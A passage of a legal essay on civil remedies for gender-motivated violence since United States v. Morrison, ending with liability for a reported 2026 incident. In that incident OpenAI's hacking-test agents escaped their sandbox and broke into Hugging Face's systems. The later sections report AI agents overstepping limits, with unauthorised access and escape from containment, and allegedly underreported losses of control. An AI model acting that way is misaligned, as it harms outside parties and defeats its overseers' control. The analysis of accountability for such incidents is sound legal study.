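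Justice Stephen Breyer made a similar argument in dissent. He pointed out that in the 1883 cases the Court had not considered a law that Congress defended as a substitute for inadequate state remedies. He also questioned why the 1994 remedy was disproportionate, since it placed few demands on the states and imposed liability for conduct that state law mostly prohibited already. Congress had reports from task forces in at least 21 states and had never found that the problem was absent from the others, he added, and the Court had never before required proof from all fifty.

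But only Justice John Paul Stevens joined that part of Breyer's opinion, and Breyer left the section 5 question undecided. The other dissenters did not reach it, so no justice voted to uphold the remedy under the Fourteenth Amendment.

A narrower remedy would probably also have been struck down, because the defendant would still have been a private person and the state's officials would still have faced no consequences. It also might not have helped Brzonkala, because Virginia was not among the 21 states whose task forces had reported. If Congress had instead required each victim to prove bias in her own case, she would have had to find out why a prosecutor declined it, which outsiders often cannot do.

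A right to sue the states or their officials would have stood a better chance. At the time, the law professors Robert Post and Reva Siegel feared otherwise, writing in *Equal Protection by Law* (2000) that the Court had sent "ominous signals" about federal antidiscrimination law because it had twice in one term found section 5 insufficient. But in *Nevada Department of Human Resources v. Hibbs* (2003), the Court let state employees sue their states for denying them family leave. Chemerinsky (2004) reads that decision as giving Congress more room under section 5 to act against race and sex discrimination, which courts already examine more strictly than other kinds. The defendant in *Hibbs* was a state agency, so the case offers little support for a law aimed at private attackers. A victim who sued the state might have received money, but her attacker would have owed her nothing under federal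 law.

### The dissents

All four dissenters thought the Commerce Clause gave Congress the power to create the remedy. Justice David Souter, writing for them, said that Congress should decide whether an activity substantially affects commerce, because it can hold hearings and gather evidence. He said judges should ask only whether Congress's conclusion was rational, and he thought the remedy clearly passed that test.

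Souter cited what he called a "mountain of data" from the hearings and from eight congressional reports. Each year, between 2,000 and 4,000 women died from domestic abuse, and more than a million needed medical help for injuries inflicted by husbands or partners. Almost half of rape victims lost their jobs or had to quit. After dark, nearly half of women did not use public transport alone, and three-quarters never went to the cinema alone. The last two figures are perhaps the most useful for a Commerce Clause argument because they show potential customers staying at home.

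Souter compared the evidence on violence against women with the evidence for the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned racial discrimination in hotels and restaurants. For that law, Congress had relied on accounts of particular businesses and cities losing money, and on evidence that Black families spent less on public accommodations than white families with similar incomes. As far as he knew, Congress had never calculated a national total. The Court upheld that law twice. In another case, the Court had said that corn production worth $5.16 million was surely not an insignificant amount of commerce, and the estimates for violence against women were hundreds of times larger.

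Souter conceded that critics could challenge some of the studies and, in a footnote, that the figures covered violence against women generally, while the remedy covered only violence with a gender motive. These weaknesses matter much less if judges ask only whether Congress was rational than if they weigh the evidence themselves, which is why the two sides could agree on the facts and disagree about the result. The majority answered that hotels and restaurants are businesses, while rape is not an economic activity, regardless of how much evidence there was.

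Souter thought the Court had tried to draw this kind of line before, with bad results. Between 1887 and 1937 it had ruled at various times that mining, manufacturing and farming-related trades were not "commerce," or that their effects on commerce were too indirect, and it had struck down federal laws on child labour and working conditions. It gave up the effort in 1937. In *Wickard* the Court had said that Congress could regulate Filburn's wheat growing, "whatever its nature," even if it was not commerce. Souter asked why it should matter whether the cause is commercial if the effects on commerce are what count.

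The majority replied that Souter had left out part of the history. In the 1937 decision that ended the old approach, the Court had warned against erasing the distinction "between what is national and what is local." The majority also said that in every case where the Court had added up local effects, including *Wickard*, the activity had looked commercial. Rehnquist seems to be right about that pattern, since Filburn ran a farm and sold part of his wheat. But the pattern does not explain why the next case must follow it, and the Court in *Wickard* plainly had not treated the point as decisive.

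The deeper disagreement was about who should protect the states from Congress. Souter thought the political process should, because voters in every state elect Congress and the framers had expected that to keep it in check. Most states had supported the remedy, and Souter wrote that they would have to "enjoy the new federalism whether they want it or not." Attorneys general from 38 states had urged Congress to pass the remedy, and 36 states and Puerto Rico asked the Court to uphold it, while only one state took the other side.

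Rehnquist replied that the division of power exists to protect the people's rights, so the states' approval could not settle the matter, and that under a written constitution Congress could not judge its own limits. This answers the argument from the states' support in principle, but it leaves the majority in the odd position of defending state authority over a subject on which most states had asked for federal help.

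Souter and Kennedy had both told Congress in 1994 that it should stop turning traditional state crimes into federal ones. But Souter argued in *Morrison* that a law can be unwise and still be constitutional.

Breyer's dissent was more practical. He doubted that judges could apply the distinction between economic and non-economic conduct. He asked whether a mugger who robs people for money is engaged in economic activity. The Court had treated loan sharking as economic activity. He also asked why Congress should be able to control smoke from factories but not from home fireplaces if both do the same damage in the next state.

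Breyer thought the exceptions made the line still harder to draw. Congress could regulate non-economic conduct in commercial places, since the Court had upheld the ban on discrimination in hotels. It could also regulate local conduct as an essential part of a wider economic scheme, and it could add a jurisdictional element to almost any law, because most everyday products have crossed a state line. Breyer imagined Congress passing the same remedy again, limited to violence that took place in public accommodations, was committed by people who had moved between states, or involved objects that had crossed state lines. Such a law might reach many of the same assaults, in which case the states would have gained little from the ruling.

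The majority had partly answered this objection in *Lopez*. It wrote that drawing the line may create "legal uncertainty," but that uncertainty is unavoidable if federal power has limits and judges enforce them. Rehnquist had also complained that Breyer could not name any activity that the states could regulate and Congress could not. In *Morrison*, Breyer came close to accepting this. He wrote that modern life is so interconnected that virtually every kind of local activity, added together, can affect commerce elsewhere, and that judges "cannot change the world." He thought courts might instead look at how carefully Congress had considered the states' interests, which in this case it had done over four years.

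Rehnquist's divorce example is a good argument that judges need some line to enforce a limit, but it doesn't establish that the best line is between economic and noneconomic activity. Breyer's examples show how blurred that line is, but his approach would leave almost no limit on the subjects Congress could regulate. Breyer's strongest argument was about the jurisdictional element. If Congress can restore much of the law through careful drafting, the ruling protects the states less than Rehnquist's language suggests.

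Thomas joined the majority but also wrote a short concurrence, which no other justice joined. He called the substantial-effects test "rootless and malleable" and said the Court should replace it with one closer to the original understanding of the Commerce Clause. That change would have put many more federal laws at risk than the four considerations did. The other four justices in the majority kept the test and enforced a limit on it.

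### What fell and what remained

The Court struck down the entire civil remedy but left the rest of the Act in place. The majority made no exception for suits against officials who committed gender-motivated crimes while using state authority, even though those cases would have involved state action. Victims could still sue such officials under Section 1983.

The rest of the Violence Against Women Act stayed in force. The federal grants to states and local programmes were not at issue, and Breyer cited them as examples of cooperation with the states. The Act also made it a crime to cross a state line to attack a partner, and Rehnquist did not question the rulings that had upheld that provision.

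The ruling ended Brzonkala's federal claim against the two men. Rehnquist wrote that if her allegations were true, "no civilized system of justice could fail to provide her a remedy," but that the remedy would have to come from Virginia.

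## What took the remedy's place?

Ten weeks after the ruling, Representative John Conyers, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, introduced a bill to bring the remedy back. More than forty other members of the House put their names to it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Violence Against Women Civil Rights Restoration Act of 2000* (2000) kept the requirement of a gender motive but added a jurisdictional element. A victim could sue only if the crime had at least one of these connections to commerce:

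- The attacker or the victim travelled in interstate commerce, or used one of its facilities, in connection with the crime. Women's eNews' *Bill Introduced for Victims of Gender-Based Crime* (2000) gave roads, telephones and the Internet as examples.
- The attacker used a weapon, drug or dangerous substance that had travelled in interstate commerce.
- The crime interfered with economic activity the victim was engaged in at the time, or the attacker meant to interfere with her economic activity.

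This was close to the law that Justice Breyer imagined in his dissent. It would have covered a shop assistant attacked at the till. It might not have covered Brzonkala, because the assault she described did not obviously involve a weapon or travel.

The bill also responded to the Court's complaint that the 1994 remedy had no consequences for state officials. It would have let the US Attorney General sue a state or local government with a pattern of sex discrimination in investigating or prosecuting these crimes. But the Attorney General could have asked only for court orders, so victims would have received no money. They would also have depended, again, on a government lawyer's decision to act.

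Courts would probably have upheld most of the new version. The Congressional Research Service's *Hate Crimes* (2002) examined bills that used a very similar list to make bias-motivated violence a federal crime. It concluded that offences with such an element had better prospects in court than offences without one. Congress passed a hate-crime law of this kind in 2009. In 2019 the Fourth Circuit, which had ruled against Brzonkala, upheld the law's use against an Amazon warehouse worker who had attacked a colleague because of his sexual orientation. The colleague was preparing packages for shipment, so the attack had interfered with commerce.

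Conyers's bill went to the House Judiciary Committee and lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2001. Congress renewed the rest of the Violence Against Women Act in the autumn of 2000, as part of a bill against human trafficking that the Senate debated on 11 October (Congressional Record, *Trafficking Victims Protection Act of 2000*, 2000). Neither that renewal nor any later one has restored the civil remedy.

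### City and state laws

New York City acted faster. In December 2000 its Council created a right to sue over gender-motivated violence, citing the "void" that *Morrison* had left. The city needed no link to interstate commerce because New York's constitution gives local governments a share of the state's general lawmaking power. The Council copied the federal definition of a gender-motivated crime word for word, according to the Second Circuit's *Parker v. Alexander* (2026), but covered misdemeanours as well as felonies. Victims had seven years to sue, compared with one year for an ordinary assault claim in New York. As under the federal remedy, they could sue without a criminal charge or conviction.

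California and Illinois followed with laws that took effect in 2003 and 2004. Both dropped the word "animus". Under California Civil Code § 52.4, a plaintiff can sue over a crime of force committed "at least in part" because of the victim's gender. She can also sue over a sexual invasion "under coercive conditions" without proving a motive. The Illinois Gender Violence Act allows the same two kinds of suit, with battery in place of a crime of force. Under either law, a plaintiff can sue whether or not anyone has brought charges, and can recover attorney's fees if she wins. The usual deadline to sue is three years in California and seven in Illinois.

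Few victims seem to have used New York City's law in its first two decades. A state appeals court apparently did not rule on how to prove animus under it until 2019, and such a basic question would probably have been settled sooner if lawyers were bringing many cases. The likely reasons for the low use are those Goldfarb had given Congress for the small number of state-law suits, plus the motive requirement and the deadline.

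The motive requirement dated from the Senate compromise of 1993. Some federal judges in New York had read the city's law as requiring separate evidence that the attacker was hostile to women. In *Breest v. Haggis* (2019), a case against the film director Paul Haggis, the state appeals court rejected that reading for rape and sexual assault, writing that "animus inheres where consent is absent." A jury later awarded the plaintiff, Haleigh Breest, $10 million. The appeals court had in effect read back into Congress's compromise wording much of what the sponsors had given up. The ruling is less help to a woman whose partner beats her, because she may still have to show his motive.

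Deadlines were a separate obstacle. In *L.G. v S.V* (2026), decided by the Supreme Court, Queens County, which is a trial court, a woman alleged that her cousin had sexually abused her from about age eleven until 2004, when she was sixteen. The city's law gives people who were minors at the time extra years to sue, but the cousin's lawyer calculated that even these had run out in 2014. She filed in February 2025, without a lawyer, and her suit was possible only because the Council had temporarily allowed expired claims.

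The third obstacle was that the attacker might be unable to pay. The New York City law originally reached only "an individual who commits" the crime. The Illinois law reached people who committed the violence themselves or personally encouraged or assisted it. California's section refers to "any responsible party" but creates no liability for an employer as such, unless the employer personally committed the violence. A victim whose attacker had no savings was therefore little better off than under the federal remedy.

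Two of the three legislatures later changed this. In 2022, New York City let victims also sue institutions that had "directed, enabled, participated in, or conspired in" the violence. Since 2024, Illinois has let victims of violence at work sue an employer that failed to supervise the attacker or to respond to complaints.

### New York's reopened window

The 2022 amendment also revived expired claims if victims filed them between March 2023 and March 2025. But CHILD USA (2025), an organisation that tracks filing deadlines, explains that for violence before 9 January 2022 the window allowed suits against individual attackers only. Hundreds of people who alleged sexual abuse in juvenile detention sued the city. A judge dismissed their cases in 2025 because of how the Council had worded the law, according to *Mayor Adams vetoes bill that’d make it easier for gender violence* (2025).

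Hundreds of people sued when old claims could go forward and there was a defendant with money, which suggests that time limits and the lack of such a defendant had been holding victims back. They sued even though they turned out to have misjudged whom the law let them sue. Publicity about sexual abuse cases since 2017 may also have helped, so the window is probably not the whole explanation.

The Council then passed a bill to let such plaintiffs try again. Mayor Eric Adams vetoed it in December 2025, but the Council overrode the veto on 29 January 2026 and created a new eighteen-month window (Pillarella, *New York City Council Passes Landmark Amendment*). According to the law firm ECBAWM's *New Lookback Window for Gender-Motivated Violence Protection Law Opens* (2026), the window covers institutions as well as attackers, even when the violence took place before the city had the law.

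Lawyers' and advocates' guides give different closing dates for the new window. An eighteen-month window starting at the override would end in late July 2027, which fits the date in Mondaq's *New Amendment to NYC's Gender Motivated Violence Act (GMVA) Expands Survivors' Rights*. CHILD USA's guide describes a one-year window that closes on 1 March 2027. A cautious victim would file by the earlier date.

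The larger uncertainty is whether the city had the power to reopen the courts in the first place. New York State had already opened two windows of its own:

| Law | Who could use it | When they could file |
|--|--|--|
| State Child Victims Act | People sexually abused as children | August 2019 to August 2021 |
| State Adult Survivors Act | People sexually abused as adults | November 2022 to November 2023 |
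| City law, first window | Victims of gender-motivated violence | March 2023 to March 2025 |

Defendants argue that the two state laws bar the city from opening a later window for old claims. Angelica Parker sued three brothers, Tal, Alon and Oren Alexander, in June 2024, alleging that they had sexually assaulted her in 2012. The brothers moved the case to federal court, where Judge Lewis Kaplan accepted this argument and dismissed the case. Another federal judge in the same district had rejected the argument a few months earlier.

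On 23 March 2026 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, declined to choose between them, finding that both sides had forceful arguments. The state laws apply "notwithstanding any provision of law" that sets a different deadline, and New York's courts often treat such wording as a sign that the legislature meant to displace conflicting laws. But the state windows only revived claims that existed under other laws, while the city had created its own claim, which also covers domestic violence and stalking. The city, which filed a brief in the case, added that the state laws set aside rules that stop people from suing, whereas its window lets people sue and so is not a deadline.

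The city seems to have a fairly good answer to the objection based on the wording, because its filing window helps victims sue, which is why the state opened its own windows.

The Second Circuit sent the question to the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, which accepted it on 16 April 2026 in *Angelica Parker v Tal Alexander*. If that court rules for the Alexanders, the window that opened in 2026 will be vulnerable to the same argument.

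State trial judges have meanwhile let cases continue. Wigdor, the law firm that represents Parker, reported one such ruling, against the artist Kehinde Wiley, in *Court Ruling Supports Denial of Dismissal Where Defendants Rely on Preemption Theory*. On 24 March, the day after the Second Circuit's decision, the Queens judge refused to dismiss the suit against the cousin as filed too late, though she told the plaintiff to add detail to her complaint. In June a federal judge dismissed the singer Dawn Richard's suit against Sean Combs, mostly because she had filed too late, but let her take one allegation to state court. ABC News' *Judge tosses out Dawn Richard's lawsuit against Sean 'Diddy' Combs* (2026) reports her lawyer as saying she would refile there under the city's law. As in the 1990s, plaintiffs are spending years defending the law before a court hears their evidence.

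### The federal rights that Congress built differently

The trafficking law of 2000 created the modern federal crimes of forced labour and sex trafficking. In 2003 Congress gave victims a right to sue their traffickers, under 18 U.S.C. § 1595. In 2008 it extended that right to cover anyone who "knowingly benefits" from taking part in a venture that they knew, or should have known, was engaged in trafficking. A hotel can therefore owe damages even if none of its staff trafficked anyone. Victims generally have ten years to sue and do not need a conviction, although the court must pause the suit during a related prosecution.

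The link to commerce comes from the underlying crime. Sex trafficking is a federal offence only if it is "in or affecting" interstate or foreign commerce. It also involves sex in exchange for something of value, so it is economic activity even in the narrow sense that Rehnquist used. The forced-labour offence has no commerce requirement, but Congress can rely on the Thirteenth Amendment, which bans slavery and involuntary servitude by private people as well as governments.

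When Congress renewed the Violence Against Women Act in 2022, it created a right to sue over the disclosure of intimate images, 15 U.S.C. § 6851. A person whose intimate image is disclosed without their consent can sue anyone who disclosed it knowing there was no consent or recklessly disregarding whether there was. The disclosure must be in or affect interstate or foreign commerce, or use a means of such commerce, such as the Internet. Plaintiffs do not have to prove a gender motive. They can claim either their actual losses or a fixed $150,000, plus attorney's fees, so they do not have to prove a dollar value for their humiliation.

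Congress wrote that section for real images. The DEFIANCE Act would extend it to sexual deepfakes, meaning realistic fake images of identifiable people. According to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), the bill would create a right to sue individuals who knowingly produce, distribute, solicit or receive them. The Senate passed an earlier version in 2024, but the House never voted on it. The Senate passed the current bill on 13 January 2026, after users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had generated sexualised images of real people. On 3 August, Steptoe listed Senate passage as the bill's latest step, so it was not yet law.

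A related law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, is already in force. It makes publishing such images a crime and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint, but it does not give the person depicted a right to sue.

### Commerce, defendants and money

| Law | Link to commerce | Who can be sued | Can the defendant usually pay? |
|--|--|--|--|
| Federal remedy of 1994 | None | The attacker | Often not |
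| Restoration bill of 2000, never passed | One of several, proved in each case | The attacker | Often not |
| New York City | Not needed | The attacker; since 2022, institutions that enabled the violence | Institutions usually can |
| Illinois | Not needed | The attacker and personal helpers; since 2024, some employers | Employers usually can |
| California | Not needed | Responsible parties, but not employers as such | Often not |
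| Trafficking, § 1595 | Part of the sex-trafficking offence; not needed for forced labour | The trafficker and those who knowingly benefit | Businesses usually can |
| Intimate images, § 6851 | Proved in each case | The person who disclosed the image | Often not |
| DEFIANCE Act, not yet law in August 2026 | Proved in each case | People who knowingly make or share the deepfake, among others | Often not |

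A jurisdictional element excludes many more victims under some of these laws than under others. Almost everyone who shares an intimate image without consent does so by phone or over the Internet, so the element in § 6851 excludes hardly any victims. The same element in a law on violence would exclude many people attacked at home by someone they live with, who were among the victims Congress was most concerned about in 1994.

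Whether victims get paid depends more on whom they can sue. In 2023 JPMorgan Chase agreed to pay $290 million to settle a suit brought on behalf of women whom Jeffrey Epstein had abused. The women argued under § 1595 that the bank had benefited from his trafficking by keeping him as a client. The bank did not admit liability, so the settlement does not establish that the women would have won. But few individual attackers could have paid even a small part of that sum.

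When the defendant is a business, it can be hard to prove that it was involved closely enough in the wrongdoing. In 2021 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, rejected claims by four women against hotel franchisors, the companies that license a brand to local owners. The women said that traffickers had sold them for sex at the hotels and that the franchisors took a share of the room revenue. The court held that collecting royalties did not amount to taking part in a venture with the traffickers.

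Two years later, the Seventh Circuit allowed a claim against the software company Salesforce to proceed. A trafficker had advertised a thirteen-year-old runaway girl on Backpage, a website notorious for such advertisements. Salesforce had sold Backpage customer-management software and, according to the complaint, had given it tailored support as it grew. The court held that the girl did not have to show that Salesforce knew about her in particular. At that stage, it was enough to allege that Salesforce should have known what kind of business it was helping to expand.

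## Who answers today when an AI system harms an outsider?

In the Salesforce case, a trafficker had committed the crime, and the court had to consider how much a less directly involved company should have known about it. People hurt by someone who used a chatbot to plan an attack are in a similar position. But in July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into another company's computers, and no one has shown that a human decided to attack it. The law has trouble with both kinds of case, for different reasons.

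### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models, including an unreleased one, could hack. The models ran as agents, carrying out long tasks without a person directing each step. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from attacking computers, to measure their full ability. It relied instead on a test environment that was supposed to have no route to the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the test answers.

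About 700 agents took part in the intrusion over roughly two and a half days, according to the complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. It later said the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected any other customer-facing models or data.

Nobody was hurt, and the main cost was probably the work of investigating and repairing the damage. The case is still a good test of the law because there is so little doubt about which company was involved. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects developers, who build AI systems, and deployers, who put them to use, to fight over who pays when a model misbehaves. Here OpenAI was both, and there was no customer to blame. If it is hard to hold anyone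 responsible for this intrusion, it will be harder when two or three companies can blame each other.

### Hacking crimes and human intent

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law on hacking, punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and obtains information from it. *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), an analysis by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, concludes that the Act would probably cover what the agents did if a human had done it. The Act is difficult to apply here because no individual directed the agents.

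Prosecutors cannot charge an AI agent, because it is not a legal person. They can charge a company, but a company has no mind of its own, so courts look at what its employees did and intended in the course of their jobs. A prosecutor would have to show that someone at OpenAI meant the agents to enter computers they had no permission to enter. Carelessness would not be enough, because even the Act's offences that cover reckless or accidental damage require the person to have entered the computer intentionally.

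Wilful blindness is probably the best substitute for direct intent. Courts treat a person as knowing a fact if he believed it was highly likely and deliberately avoided finding out. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) summarises a complaint that could support such an argument. It alleges that agents had reached the internet by 26 May, that OpenAI took offline an internal system they had compromised on 5 July, and that it restarted the tests two days later. The agents were inside Hugging Face within the week. If the complaint is right, people at OpenAI knew before the attack that their containment had failed at least once. It is harder to show that any of them believed the agents would break into another company and deliberately avoided finding out.

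The complaint also cites records in which some agents described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical." That statement would be very useful to a prosecutor if it came from a human employee, but it is far from clear that a court would treat an AI agent's text as something the company knew.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, raised the same problem at a Senate hearing on 30 September. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports his view that hacking laws could be of limited use because they require proof of intent, a standard written for human perpetrators. He thought state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices offered better routes. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, plans a bill clarifying that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies, so he evidently thinks the present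 law is not clear enough.

Federal prosecutors have said very little. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement, according to KQED. President Donald Trump has said that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand. On 9 October, Eastland reports, Trump's new AI task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and to "remedy any and all harm," but it specified no penalty. By early December 2026 there were no reports that prosecutors had brought a federal charge over Hugging Face or decided not to.

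Prosecutors generally have five years to charge a federal crime, so they could still act as late as July 2031. Their silence so far doesn't mean they have decided not to prosecute. If they do decline, it may be for reasons unrelated to intent. Their manual lets them decline a case when there is an adequate noncriminal alternative, and OpenAI already faces several civil suits over its agents.

Hugging Face would have had the same repairs to make if a foreign state had carried out the intrusion on purpose. KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, to imagine that case. Chaudhry thought it would eventually lead to an indictment or sanctions.

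### What the states have done

State officials moved faster than federal ones. By early August, fifteen state attorneys general led by Brenna Bird of Iowa had told OpenAI to keep all material about the intrusion. In their letter, quoted in MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026), they wrote that OpenAI "may have violated State and federal law," including consumer protection and data privacy laws. A preservation letter does not start a case, but it makes a missing document much harder for a company to explain later.

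Alabama and Delaware went further and issued subpoenas, which are legal demands for information. Delaware has a particular interest because OpenAI is incorporated there. The state's Department of Justice approved the company's for-profit restructuring a year before it served the subpoena, according to Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*.

Investigators need such powers because companies do not have to disclose much. California's law on the most advanced AI models took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. KQED reports that this covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion on its own. A smaller organisation with weaker security might never have learned that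 it had a claim.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects the idea of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable." It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it strictly controlled such tests. It also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint.

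The suit makes two claims under state law. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is public nuisance, which means interfering with a right that a whole community shares, which here would be the safe use of computers connected to the internet. Neither claim requires California to prove that anyone at OpenAI meant to break into Hugging Face, the requirement that makes a hacking prosecution difficult.

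Bonta wants court orders changing how OpenAI works, the return of improperly obtained money, the surrender of profits, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. The total penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If a judge counted 80 losses of control once for each defendant, it would be $400,000. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a separate case, values OpenAI at over $850 billion. The penalty could be far larger if the judge instead counted every customer misled by a safety promise.

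Hugging Face would probably not receive any of this money. Civil penalties go to the public, and restitution returns money that a defendant took, but OpenAI's agents took data. The suit might make another intrusion less likely, but it isn't designed to compensate Hugging Face for the first one.

In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. His complaint about Bonta's choice of defendant is fair, but it is not much of a defence, because the danger was easier to foresee if every lab knew about it.

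The state also alleges that OpenAI answered state subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information," blog posts and redacted messages (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Pusateri said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. If a state attorney general with subpoena powers has trouble getting the records, a private plaintiff will probably have more trouble.

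### The private suit that came first

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a small non-profit based in New York, sued in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September, seven weeks before California did. Its case seems to be the first public one that tries to hold an AI developer liable for harm done by its own runaway systems, according to a CNBC report cited by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

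LASST argues that OpenAI broke California's hacking law, which applies to anyone who knowingly accesses a computer without permission "or causes" it "to be accessed." The words "or causes" help a plaintiff because they cover access by a program as well as by a person. Proving that OpenAI acted "knowingly" is still an obstacle. LASST says OpenAI's staff caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST also relies on a California law, in force since January 2026, that stops a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously, but a plaintiff must still prove knowledge under the hacking law.

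California's hacking law lets the owner or lessee of a computer or data sue for damages. LASST owned nothing that the agents touched, so it sued under the Unfair Competition Law, which treats the breach of almost any other law as an unlawful business practice. It also argued that OpenAI acts unfairly when it leaves others to bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions.

A private plaintiff can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if it has itself lost money or property. LASST says that its employees set aside other projects for dozens of hours to brief officials, other groups and the public on the intrusion. There is precedent for treating such time as a loss. In 2023 the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna because the association's staff had spent about 200 hours responding to an Aetna policy that it considered unlawful. The court reasoned that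 salaried time has monetary value and that the association had lost the use of it. But the court excluded time spent preparing a lawsuit.

OpenAI can therefore ask what LASST's staff would otherwise have been doing. A group that exists to bring legal cases about dangerous technology may find it hard to show that three briefings on the subject diverted it from its work. The hours are also fewer than in the Aetna case, although the court did not set a minimum.

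LASST seeks an injunction rather than damages. It asks the court to forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" any computer without authorisation, including through its agents. The word "knowingly" would weaken that order, because OpenAI could say after the next escape that it had not known about that one either. LASST also asks for a broader ban on unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Lotz that an injunction would push OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop their systems. An order that named particular precautions, such as a halt to testing after an escape, would probably do more to bring about that change.

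OpenAI called the Hugging Face episode "a serious incident" and the lawsuit "completely without merit." By early December there were no reports of a ruling. Whitmer also joined the legal team in a second, broader case. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), dated 12 November, four non-profits sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. As in the first suit, the plaintiffs want court orders under the Unfair Competition Law. Besides the Hugging Face episode, they list incidents that include a false report to the Philadelphia police and unauthorised access to an Australian health database.

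### What Hugging Face could claim for itself

Whitmer said that LASST went ahead because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff," was doing nothing, and that there were "structural reasons" for this. The published remarks do not include those reasons. OpenAI publishes some of its own models on Hugging Face's site, so commercial ties may be one. A private right of action lets victims sue even if prosecutors do not act, but it does not help when the victim would rather not sue.

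Hugging Face has a federal claim, at least on paper. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act contains a civil remedy, § 1030(g), which Congress added in the same September 1994 crime law that created the remedy for gender-motivated violence. As with that remedy, a victim can sue whether or not a prosecutor has acted. The Act protects computers "used in or affecting" interstate or foreign commerce, which includes practically every computer connected to the internet, so the computer remedy has the link to commerce that Brzonkala's lacked.

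Section 1030(g) lets a person who suffers "damage or loss" from a violation of the Act sue for compensation and a court order. She must also show that the conduct involved at least one of five kinds of harm:

- losses of at least $5,000 within a year;
- interference with someone's medical diagnosis or care;
- physical injury;
- a threat to public health or safety;
- damage to certain government computers, such as those used for national defence.

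Most plaintiffs rely on the first. "Loss" includes the reasonable cost of responding to an intrusion, assessing the damage and restoring the system. If ten engineers each spent an eight-hour day on the clean-up at $70 an hour, the bill would be $5,600, and Hugging Face surely spent more than that. Its customers would find it harder to show a loss. In 2021 the U.S. Supreme Court said the Act's definitions focus on technological harms, such as corrupted files. A customer who knows only that an agent copied a private dataset may have no "loss" in this sense, even if the customer has lost something valuable.

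A company like Hugging Face could easily meet the threshold, but it would also have to prove the violation itself. A civil plaintiff under § 1030(g) needs less evidence than a prosecutor but must prove the same elements, so Hugging Face would still have to show that someone at OpenAI intended the access. It could argue instead that OpenAI had built a leaky test environment, but in 2001 Congress barred suits under this section for "the negligent design or manufacture" of hardware or software. The bar protects software companies from federal hacking suits every time a customer finds a bug, and it would also protect an AI developer whose worst fault was carelessness.

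That bar does not affect claims under state law, where negligence is the usual basis for a suit. But Hugging Face could lose a negligence suit because courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses. In 2019 the California Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost customers when a huge gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes. The businesses had suffered no injury or property damage. Hugging Face would answer that the agents had tampered with its servers, which are property. It might well be right, but its argument would be weaker if its losses were mostly staff time.

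| Law | Who can bring a case | What they must prove about the defendant's mind | What Hugging Face could get |
|--|--|--|--|
| Federal hacking crimes | Federal prosecutors | Someone intended the unauthorised access | Repayment of losses after a conviction |
| § 1030(g) | A person with the required damage or loss | The same | Compensation and a court order |
| California's hacking law | Prosecutors; the owner or lessee of the computer or data | Someone knowingly gained or caused the access | Compensation, a court order and perhaps legal fees |
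| California's Unfair Competition Law | Public lawyers; anyone who lost money or property | Usually nothing, unless the case rests on breach of a law that requires it | A court order, but no damages |
| Negligence | The injured person | Nothing; a lack of reasonable care is enough | Compensation, if the loss is more than financial |

Compensation is easiest to win under laws that require proof of knowledge or intent, which are the hardest things to prove in this case. A plaintiff can avoid that requirement by suing for negligence or under the Unfair Competition Law, but may then recover little or no money. Hugging Face has two years to bring a claim under § 1030(g), so it could still sue until July 2028.

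### When a user commits the violence

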